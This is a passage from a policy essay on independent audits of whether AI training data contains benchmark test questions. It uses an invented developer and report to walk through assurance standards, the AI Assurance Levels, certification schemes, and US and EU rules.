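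A few copies of the FieldMath questions early in training would therefore probably have done little to raise the score of Heron 2, which trained on 15 trillion tokens. This estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, and larger models memorize more from the same number of copies. A small-scale experiment at Alder should at least match Heron 2's training in the leaked text's share of the corpus and the stage at which it appears.

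Leaks in fine-tuning are more worrying. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six reasoning benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a version fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that intensive fine-tuning on test questions raised scores by between about 2 and nearly 79 points, depending on the model and the test, so no single rate can convert leaked questions into extra points. The auditor should record how many copies of each question the model saw and at which stage, because these details are a better guide to the likely effect than the number of leaked questions alone.

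### When nearly every question is flagged

If the search flags 950 of 1,000 questions, comparing scores on the flagged and clean questions is nearly useless. The score on the remaining 50 would have a margin of error of about 13 points, and the few questions that weren't copied probably differ from the rest in other ways too. A broad enough match rule may leave no clean questions, as Spiesberger and colleagues found when they looked for tasks equivalent to those in MBPP.

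An auditor who reads the matches may find that most are harmless, as OpenAI did for GPT-3's reading tests, or may confirm the problem. OpenAI also found that its training data contained nearly all of several tests of how well a model predicts text. It left the results on those tests out of the GPT-3 paper because it could not extract a reliable clean set.

If the leaks are real, the auditor can responsibly report how many questions the training data contained, how many appeared with their answers, and that the comparison cannot show how much they raised the score. Writing that the audit "found no evidence of inflation" would be wrong, because the comparison could hardly have found any. Calling the score inflated would also go too far, since a strong model might have reached it without the leaks. Until someone tests the model on fresh questions, the published score is poor evidence of how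 well the model handles problems it has not seen.

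## What an auditor could certify

Alder Labs' auditor has searched the files, measured how well the search works and tested for missing data. The auditor must now report the result in words that outsiders can rely on. "We searched these files and found two questions" is weaker than "Alder Labs' claim is true" and needs less evidence. Accountants have standard forms of report for both kinds of statement, which they also use outside finance, for example to report whether a company complied with a law.

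### The forms of report

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant and the client agree on a list of checks. The accountant carries them out and reports the results without giving an opinion, so readers judge for themselves whether the results matter. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) includes a model report on a company's purchasing. The accountant identifies 37 contracts worth more than $25,000 and checks whether at least three approved contractors bid for each. One, for $65,000, had no bidding, and the accountant reports this along with management's explanation that there was an emergency.

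The accountant must refuse checks that are clearly unsuitable, but doesn't otherwise vouch for them. The accountant may not have to be independent of the client either. A developer could therefore ask for a weak search and get an accurate report on it.

If readers want a conclusion, the auditor has to provide assurance, meaning the degree of confidence the conclusion should give them. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022), the board's general standard for assurance outside financial accounts, defines two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of wrongly accepting the claim acceptably low, and states a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came up that suggests the claim is materially wrong. The report must say that this assurance is substantially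 lower than reasonable assurance. Even at this level, an auditor who notices a possible material error must investigate until it is clear whether the claim is wrong. The definitions put no percentage on either risk.

An auditor who can't accept the whole claim has three other options. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the claim except for a stated problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor rejects it. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give an opinion because there is too little evidence.

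| Form of report | How its main sentence might read for Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Agreed-upon procedures | "We ran the agreed search on the files that Alder Labs listed, and it matched two questions and no solutions." |
| Limited assurance | "Nothing that we found causes us to believe that Alder Labs' statement is wrong." |
| Reasonable assurance | "In our opinion, Alder Labs' statement is correct." |
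| Qualified opinion | "In our opinion, except for any matches that the missing files may contain, Alder Labs' statement is correct." |
| Adverse opinion | "In our opinion, Alder Labs' statement is wrong, because 40 of the questions are present." |
| Disclaimer | "We could not examine the reinforcement learning tasks, so we express no opinion on Alder Labs' statement." |

Accountants would normally add "in all material respects" to several of these sentences. But Alder's statement already allows for five questions, so adding the phrase would make it unclear whether six would pass.

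Under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor chooses between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer by judging how much the missing evidence could matter, and should ordinarily disclaim if the client imposed a significant restriction. In a qualified opinion, the words "except for" must refer to what the missing evidence might have shown, not just to the fact that it was missing. The standard also rules out softer phrases such as "subject to".

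Even a tiny missing part of the corpus could contain more than five FieldMath questions, so the auditor has to consider where the missing data came from. The auditor might issue a qualified opinion if a batch of court records was lost, but would issue a disclaimer of opinion if the lost data was a set of mathematics problems.

### Which claims an auditor can support

The four claims about contamination range from "we ran a filter" to "the score was not inflated". The second claim, about copies, should be split in two because searching the files is much easier than showing that none are missing.

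| Claim | Strongest report that the evidence could usually support |
|---|---|
| The developer ran a stated filter on stated files | reasonable assurance |
| The listed files contain no more than a stated number of copies | reasonable assurance |
| All the training data contains no more than that number | limited assurance, or reasonable assurance if an outsider secured records during training |
| No paraphrases or translations remain | agreed-upon procedures, with the recall of the search |
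| Overlap did not raise the score | agreed-upon procedures, with the score comparisons and their margins of error |
| There is no contamination of any kind | none |

The search leaves little doubt that the listed files contain at most five FieldMath questions. Suppose they contained six, and the search had a 94% chance of finding each, the low end of the earlier example's range for reformatted copies. If the search misses questions independently, the chance that it finds two or fewer is about 2 in 10,000. The claim about solutions is harder to support because the limit is zero, and at the same recall the search would have a 6% chance of missing a single reformatted solution.

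Nobody can calculate a similar figure for the chance that Alder left out a dataset. For Heron 2, the auditor has to rely partly on Alder's own logs, so the auditor should offer at most limited assurance on the full statement.

No auditor should certify that a model is free of all contamination. That phrase has no agreed definition, so the auditor would have no criteria to apply. The search may have missed paraphrases, and the developer may have trained on data it did not list. Better searches and records would reduce both risks, but an auditor cannot check the data against tests that nobody has written yet. A benchmark published next spring may reuse web pages that Heron 2 has already trained on, as happened with GPT-3. Alder could also fine-tune the model on FieldMath after the audit and keep the name Heron 2.

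### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how hard a dishonest company would have to work to fool the auditor, whereas the accountants' levels describe how sure the auditor is. The AALs are designed for auditing the safety and security of leading AI companies, not benchmark contamination.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access to training data | What the auditor could still miss |
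|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | the company's statements about its training | any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | months, $1 million or more | subsets of the data and samples of the logs | undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | several years, several million dollars a year | all the data, with detailed logs | deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties |
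| AAL-4, very high | continuous, several million dollars a year | the right to inspect the data, with tamper-evident logs | entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly queries the model and interviews a few staff. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and interviews staff across several departments. The auditor could then confirm that the company followed its release procedure for one model.

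An AAL-3 auditor may examine any system or decision, and could conclude that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. At AAL-4, several independent teams make unannounced inspections and test the hardware for tampering. They could determine whether a company had obeyed a restriction on fine-tuning, even if it was trying to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible.

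A contamination audit doesn't fit neatly into this scale. AAL-2 provides only subsets of the data, which are of little use for finding rare copies. AAL-3 provides all the data, but it gives assurance only about large undisclosed training runs, and training once on FieldMath would take about a hundred-millionth of the computation used for Heron 2. AAL-3 also includes years of access to a company's decisions, while the auditor needs only a few weeks to read a corpus. The New York newspapers obtained roughly that kind of inspection right in 2024. Alder's auditor would have AAL-3's access to data but would be little better than an AAL-2 auditor at detecting a lie. Reporting both facts would be clearer than picking one level.

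Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. They cite *AS 3105* in support, although the usual response under that standard is a disclaimer of opinion. A disclaimer seems more accurate for contamination, since a refusal doesn't show how many test questions are in the data. Readers can still draw their own conclusions from the refusal.

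### Fairly Trained's certificate for licensed data

The closest existing certification for training data concerns copyright. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that launched in January 2024, certifies companies that train generative AI only on material they have the right to use. Its early certifications went to several music companies and a language model.

Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be covered by a contract with a rights holder, carry a suitable open license, be in the public domain worldwide, or belong to the developer. Any outside model that the developer builds on or uses to generate synthetic data must meet the same conditions. The developer also needs a robust process for checking suppliers' rights and recording which data went into each training run.

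An applicant fills out a short form, sends a written submission and pays a fee. Fairly Trained reviews the submission, may ask for more information, and reassesses the certificate every year. Its description of the process does not include inspecting the training files, comparing the logs with the list of datasets or searching the data. The fees are probably too low to cover much of this work. A company with more than $10 million in revenue pays $6,500 in the first year, about 2% of the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit.

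The certificate therefore rests mainly on what the company writes about itself. According to *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?*, Fairly Trained also relies on companies to report any change in their practices that would disqualify them, and it reserves the right to withdraw a certificate if new information comes to light.

A contamination audit could still borrow from this scheme. Requiring developers to record the data behind every training run would give an auditor an inventory that many developers may lack. The rule on outside models covers one way test questions can enter training data unnoticed. But the certificate is not evidence against contamination, because if FieldMath carried an open license, a developer could train on every question and solution and still qualify.

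### A sample report

ISAE 3000 doesn't prescribe a layout, but it does require a report to identify the claim, the criteria, the level of assurance and the work behind the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor should list what the audit excluded and why. For Heron 2, an invented firm might write:

> **Independent assurance report on Alder Labs' statement about FieldMath**
>
> To the board of Alder Labs and anyone who relies on Heron 2's published FieldMath score
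>
> *Scope.* Alder Labs states that no more than five of the 500 questions in FieldMath 1.2, and none of the 500 solutions, are present in the training data of Heron 2. We attach the full statement, which includes the match rule. Alder Labs is responsible for the statement, and we are responsible for our conclusions. We did not examine paraphrases, translations, other benchmarks or any effect on the score.
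>
> *Independence.* A university drew our firm at random from four candidates. Alder Labs paid our fee into escrow before we began and buys nothing else from us.
>
> *Method.* Between October 12 and November 6, 2026, we searched all the files that Alder Labs supplied, about 15 trillion tokens, and read every match. To look for missing data, we compared the inventory with invoices and storage, and traced 300 random training steps to the files. We also watched Alder Labs repeat the fine-tuning on example answers, which reproduced the recorded weights exactly.
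>
> *Recall.* The search found all 200 exact copies that we planted, and 194 of 200 copies with different formatting.
>
> *Findings.* Two questions, numbers 118 and 307, are present in three web pages in the pretraining data. We found no solutions.
>
> *Scope limitations.* Before the audit, Alder Labs deleted 12,000 of the 2.4 million user conversations in its pretraining data after privacy requests. We found no FieldMath text in the rest. We could not repeat the reinforcement learning stage. No outsider held fingerprints of the data from the time of training, so we relied partly on Alder Labs' own logs.
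>
> *Conclusion on the files supplied (reasonable assurance).* In our opinion, these files contain no more than five of the questions and none of the solutions.
>
> *Conclusion on all the training data (limited assurance, qualified).* Except for any matches that the deleted conversations may have contained, nothing that we found causes us to believe that Alder Labs' statement is wrong. We did less work on completeness than reasonable assurance would require, and this conclusion gives substantially less assurance than the first.
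>
> *Expiry.* This report applies only to the weights released on September 14, 2026, and to FieldMath 1.2. We will correct or withdraw it if we learn of training data that Alder Labs did not list. It expires on November 20, 2027.
>
> Larch Assurance, November 20, 2026

The standard classifies each engagement as either reasonable or limited assurance, so the two conclusions would formally come from two engagements reported in one document. An AI evaluator that isn't an accounting firm could do this work, but to cite the standard it would have to follow ethics and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accounting profession's.

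Audit findings expire for different reasons. Brundage and colleagues argue that a certificate should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when they change. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates audits of a model's behavior as the fastest to go out of date, since people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. A finding about copied text lasts longer. If three web pages in Heron 2's training data contained two FieldMath questions in August 2026, that will still be true in 2030.

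Changes to the product are a bigger problem. If Alder releases new weights under the same name, the report should not cover the new version. New evidence may also emerge, for example from a former employee who remembers another dataset. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor does not have to keep looking for evidence once the report is signed, but must respond to facts learned later that might have changed it. The fixed date is a backstop, since Alder must confirm every year that it knows of no further data.

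### Whether a narrow certificate gives false comfort

Many more people will see "independently audited" beside the 81% score than will read the full report, and some will assume that the auditor ruled out every kind of contamination. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, likewise warns that customers may mistake the limited findings of an AI safety assessment for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside its scope. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but there is also evidence from other fields that certificates can mislead.

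TRUSTe awarded privacy seals to websites. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* examined more than 500,000 popular sites. SiteAdvisor, a service that Edelman advised, rated 5.4% of those with the seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* blames a lack of substantial checking, which made the seal most attractive to sites that had trouble earning trust in other ways. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal, and that every successful one had to change something first. This shows the seal had some requirements, but it doesn't explain why sites with the seal did worse.

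In the gold trade, the London Bullion Market Association certified the refiner Argor-Heraeus every year from at least 2013 to 2018, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). The association's guidance required refiners to identify human rights risks and to suspend suppliers where serious abuses were possible. Human Rights Watch says the refiner failed to do this for five years at one mine, Lega Dembi. The association said it could not disclose the audit reports, and the only public summary, from 2018, doesn't mention the mine.

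These cases are good evidence against light checks and secret reports, but weaker evidence against narrow claims. TRUSTe's seal suggested more than its checks could support. Gold buyers could not find out whether the auditors had looked at Lega Dembi. Readers of Alder's report would learn which files the auditor searched and what share of planted copies the auditor found.

Certifiers can also make a narrow certificate harder to misread. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may not use a symbol unless the written report is readily available with it, so a badge on Alder's website would have to link to the full report. Fairly Trained introduced a similar safeguard in 2024. Its *Updating our individual model certification* says that a company with only some of its models certified must tell users which parts of its system the certificate does not cover.

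Certifiers can also evaluate and discipline their auditors. Verra, which certifies carbon credits, introduced scorecards for auditors in 2024 and can suspend those who do poor work, according to its *Beyond the Headlines*. Verra wrote that document to defend its own program, and the scorecards don't prove that audits improved.

None of these measures would stop a developer from choosing what to certify. Alder could commission audits for ten benchmarks and publish only the one that came out clean. Even if that report were accurate, readers would get the wrong impression of the other nine scores. To prevent this, Alder would have to announce the list of benchmarks before the search began, and the auditor would need the right to publish the result for each, including any on which it gave no opinion.

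## Why no such audit regime exists and what comes nearest

Larch Assurance's report is invented because there is no real one to quote. As of early December 2026, no developer is known to have published an outside auditor's finding on whether its private training data contains benchmark questions. None of the laws, bills or industry agreements described below requires such a finding.

An audit regime would need an outsider who searches private corpora for named tests, rules that apply to more than one model, and published results. Several existing arrangements have some of these features. Zhang and colleagues wrote a common protocol, but the developers ran the search themselves. IBM named an independent party with direct access to its data, but having access is different from searching the data for test questions. Courts have let outsiders search OpenAI's data, but for copyrighted works. Fairly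 Trained certifies many companies but does not search their files. A developer may also have paid for a confidential search, but people who compare scores can't use results they haven't seen.

*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), an overview of US bills, executive actions and industry plans, attributes the growing calls for outside assessments to a different concern, the risks and harms of AI systems.

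### State laws

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if they earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York law have no equivalent requirement, and that penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

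The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act's safety rules. The main rule is to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, much as OpenAI did with the newspapers.

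The audit provisions don't mention training data. An auditor could presumably ask for some of the data if the developer's safety plan depended on it, for example if the developer had promised to remove texts about making viruses. The act also forbids misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the safety plan, so publishing an inflated mathematics score would not violate this ban.

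Even a safety auditor has some reason to care about contamination. If a model has trained on a test of knowledge about biological weapons, its inflated score will make it look more dangerous than it is, which is a fairly harmless error. But if it has trained on a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests, it will look safer than it is. An auditor of a developer that relies on refusal tests could reasonably ask to search the fine-tuning data for those tests. The act probably allows this but doesn't require it.

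The computing threshold also leaves out many models with published benchmark scores. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter. Heron 2 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it would cross the threshold only if it had more than about 1.1 trillion active parameters.

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The first (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An earlier version, analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a state commission to write the assessment standards. The final law instead requires the agency to convene working groups, including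 AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. The law gives developers one mild incentive to use these standards, which is that an audit that followed one is relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

The second law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. Registered auditors must be independent of the client, keep their evidence for ten years, and report any material gaps in their access. A contamination report needs the same disclosure. But a covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of Alder's claim about FieldMath would probably not qualify, since no California law is known to require a developer to keep test questions out of its training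 data. Neither law gives an auditor a right to see that data.

Virginia has so far only ordered a study of how to license such auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

### Federal bills and the White House accord

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would create two levels of audit. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. One with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety measures were good enough, not just whether it had followed its own plan.

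The verifier could demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff, and would report at least every six months. Its reports would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold them back. The verifier would also have to describe any material limits on its access. These are good terms that a contamination audit could copy, but the bill directs all of the verifier's work at catastrophic risk. The benchmarks mentioned in its licensing rules are the tests that the verifier would use.

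In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan had released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Under this draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), licensed verifiers would audit large developers twice a year, again to check how well they manage catastrophic risk. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating AI model development. DLA Piper thinks this could override the Illinois law, in which case the only existing audit requirement might never take effect.

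The White House has relied on a voluntary accord, dated September 29, 2026. It calls for four layers of protection: the company's own controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls cover dangerous abilities and unintended behavior, such as hacking, but not published benchmark scores. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

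The signatories later agreed on dates. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX will each hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, but they have no deadline for finishing the audits. Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company or what independence requires. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits.

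### The EU's powers to inspect data

European law comes closer because it explicitly covers training data. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives national authorities full access, where their work requires it, to the training, validation and testing datasets of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or grade exams. Developers must also state how accurate these systems are. An authority that doubted the stated accuracy of a hiring tool could check whether the tool's test cases were also in its training data, which would in effect be a contamination audit.

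However, this power belongs to a public authority that inspects when it sees a need rather than auditing every system, and that must keep trade secrets confidential. The power also doesn't extend to a general-purpose language model just because it has a high benchmark score. Most of the act's high-risk rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

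Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which covers general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model to check whether it complies with the act, if the developer's documents don't settle this, or to investigate risks on a European scale. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The article doesn't mention training datasets, although the Commission can separately request documents and further information from the developer. The developer must also publish a summary of its training data, but this is far too general to show whether the data contains particular test questions. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU act with the earlier California and New York laws as relying mostly on what developers disclose about themselves.

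| Measure | Who faces a check | Purpose of the check | Access to training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | large developers of very large models | compliance with safety rules | only if needed for that purpose |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | nobody, unless another law requires it | risk, or compliance with state law | no right of access |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | large developers, with stricter checks for the largest | control of catastrophic risk | only if needed for that purpose |
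| White House accord, voluntary | six companies | whether safety controls work | not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 74 | developers of high-risk systems | compliance with the act | full datasets, where needed |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | developers of general-purpose models | compliance and large-scale risks | model and source code, datasets not named |

None of these measures is meant to verify benchmark scores. Only Article 74 gives anyone an explicit right to inspect the data, and it mostly applies to products other than the models on public leaderboards.

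### Trade secrets, copyright and personal data

Developers' most familiar objection is that an auditor could take their trade secrets, such as the data mixture, to a rival. But Illinois and the drafters of the FRONTIER Act both decided that secure premises and limits on copying would protect secrets well enough. OpenAI has already had to let opposing lawyers in a lawsuit search its data on similar terms, and a neutral auditor should be less of a threat than they were. The objection justifies strict conditions on audits, but not refusing them altogether.

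Copyright is a more serious obstacle. If an auditor finds FieldMath solutions in Heron 2's training data, the test's owner learns that Alder Labs copied them. Other claimants could ask a court for the auditor's notes. The Illinois law exempts audit papers that reach state officials from freedom-of-information requests, but a court might still order Alder or its auditor to produce them.

An audit may not add much to this risk for a developer already in court, since the claimants can get a search of their own, but a developer that nobody has sued has more to lose. Keeping only match counts would reduce the risk. Lawmakers could also bar the use of audit findings in copyright cases, but that would favor developers over authors whose work they may have used unlawfully. Until courts decide more of these cases, a lawyer could reasonably advise a developer against a voluntary audit.

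Personal data is probably the easiest of these problems to manage. User conversations can contain medical details or business secrets, and a company that promised to protect them shouldn't let strangers read them. But a program can search the conversations without showing them to anyone, and the auditor needs to read only the matches, which should be rare because few private conversations will contain half of a FieldMath question. The auditor may need to read more when searching for paraphrases or missing data, so the developer could remove names first or have someone bound by stricter rules check those files.

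### Cost, speed and missing criteria

An audit like Heron 2's would cost more in staff time than in computing. If four specialists worked full-time for six weeks at $300 an hour, their time would cost $288,000. The n-gram search would add almost nothing to this, though a search by meaning could add about three quarters of that amount. A company covered by the Illinois law could easily afford the staff cost, which is less than 0.06% of $500 million, but a university or start-up might not be able to. Desai warns that an expensive assurance process would shut out smaller firms and leave gaps in the market. Some small developers could more cheaply publish their data, as the Olmo team did.

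Delay is a better objection than cost. Larch signed its report 67 days after Alder released Heron 2. By then, the score would have appeared in news stories and sales presentations, and Alder might have been about to release Heron 3. If Alder had to wait for the report before publishing its score, a rival could launch first.

Safety assessments have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework under which a federal agency would evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if the agency missed its deadline. A contamination audit could reduce the delay by starting early, because most pretraining data is ready long before the model is. A developer may also reuse much of that data in its next model, so later audits could search mainly the new files, provided fingerprints showed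 that the old ones had not changed. Developers could also publish a model's benchmark score on release day, marked "not yet audited".

The lack of agreed criteria is a common argument against AI audits in general. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". The chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, told lawmakers that there are no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's work, and that a registry without them would lead to poor audits and distrust. Chamber members might have to pay for audits, but the point is fair. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which is more sympathetic to outside assessment, also says it is very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know.

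This argument is weaker for contamination than for safety. Experts can disagree about whether a company has done enough to prevent a catastrophe, but a search for copied text has a definite answer once everyone accepts the same match rule. A benchmark's owner could publish a match rule with its questions. The first version would probably have mistakes, but users could correct them in the next.

### Nobody asks for the certificate

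These obstacles would matter less if someone insisted on an audit. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to the firms that audit large companies' accounts, and its chief executive, Rob Ellerveld, told the California committee that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements". But investors and lenders can lose a lot of money if a company's accounts are false, and the law requires listed companies to have them audited. Someone who relies on a benchmark score usually has less to lose. A business choosing between Heron 2 and its rival can test both models on a week's worth of its own work, and will learn more from this than from a three-point difference on FieldMath.

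Many customers can run their own trials, which gives them a good reason not to pay for an audit. This reason applies less to people who can't, such as small investors, journalists and officials who use benchmark scores to follow AI progress. They all benefit from a reliable score, but none of them benefits enough to pay for an audit on their own.

In theory, developers with honest scores should volunteer for audits. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that when sellers can prove their quality, buyers may take silence as a bad sign. Suppose contamination has raised four developers' scores by 0, 2, 4 and 6 points. Readers who know only the average would subtract 3 points from each score, so the developers with inflation of 0 and 2 points would gain by proving it. Readers would then subtract 5 points from each of the other two scores, so the developer with 4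 points of inflation would also gain from an audit. After that audit, readers could infer that the last developer's score was inflated by 6 points.

No such audit regime exists because readers don't discount unaudited scores. News stories and company announcements usually present all scores alike, whether or not anyone has checked the training data. A developer that pays for an audit therefore gains nothing if the result is good and loses if it is bad. The company Writer took a similar risk when it reported the overlap between its training data and benchmarks. This reasoning also depends on audits being cheap and readers trusting them, and neither is certain yet.

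### Whether private and fresh tests make audits unnecessary

Some people would instead test models on questions that only a small group has seen, or that were written after the model finished training, because the corpus shouldn't contain them. This is usually a better use of money. If an expert charges $500 for each new problem, a test of 500 problems costs $250,000, a little less than the staff time for Heron 2's audit. The test can also be used on every developer's models until the questions leak, while the audit covers only one model.

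Private tests have drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, and they may distrust the test's owner if a developer paid for the test, as with FrontierMath. Testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers also reveals the questions to the developer. The developer can promise not to store them, but an auditor would have to verify this by inspecting the storage settings and searching later training data for the questions.

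Fresh tests avoid this problem for the first round of models, but they make it harder to compare models over time. If this year's model scores 75% on new questions and last year's scored 70% on old ones, the new questions may just have been easier. The tester can rerun last year's model on the new questions if that model is still available. Neither private nor fresh tests could have settled the dispute over Llama 4.

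Fresh or private tests would therefore be the sensible choice for most comparisons. Audits would be worth paying for when many people rely on a public test that is hard to replace, such as one that took scarce experts years to write, or when a developer has made a specific claim about its data that others have good reason to doubt.

### Who could create demand

Leaderboards could change developers' incentives fastest. A site that ranks models could put audited and unaudited scores in separate columns, or rank unaudited models below audited ones with similar scores. It wouldn't need developers' permission, because it can test any model on sale. If only one leaderboard did this, developers could ignore it and quote another, so the change would probably have to start with one that customers and journalists already use.

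The owner of a private test can refuse to run it for a developer that won't accept an audit. Owners of public tests have less control, since anyone can download the questions and publish a score, but they can decide which results to list on their own websites.

Large customers could put the requirement in a contract. A bank or government department spending tens of millions of dollars on a model could ask for an audit of the scores in the sales presentation, or for a refund if those scores prove inflated. Desai argues that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed it, what the assessors examined and what they left out. Most buyers would still learn more from testing models on their own tasks, so this demand would probably come from those who have to justify a purchase to auditors or the public.

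Insurers are less likely to ask for an audit, because an inflated mathematics score rarely causes the kind of loss they cover. Medicine might be an exception. If a hospital chose a model for its score on an exam that the model had memorized, and patients were harmed, the hospital's insurer could have to pay. The California rule that makes some audits relevant in court gives insurers another reason to be interested.

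Regulators have the most power, and they may not always need new laws. The US Federal Trade Commission already requires companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims in their advertising, which could include benchmark scores. Illinois could extend its ban on misleading statements to published scores and have the yearly auditor check a few of them. One objection is that an inflated score does much less harm than the disasters these laws are meant to prevent, and regulators may prefer to spend an auditor's limited time on those.

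A government agency could also do the audits. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five leading AI companies, assessment by the government could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. This approach suits a contamination search because one small team with the right software could search all five companies' data. But many more than five companies publish benchmark scores, and some would be reluctant to show their data to a government that might regulate or prosecute them.

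Safety audits may make it easier to add contamination audits. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, several developers will soon have outside auditors with signed confidentiality agreements and access to internal systems. The six companies that signed the White House accord could ask their auditors to search the training data for a short list of public benchmarks. The auditors would still have to look for missing datasets, but much of the work of vetting people and agreeing on security would already be done.
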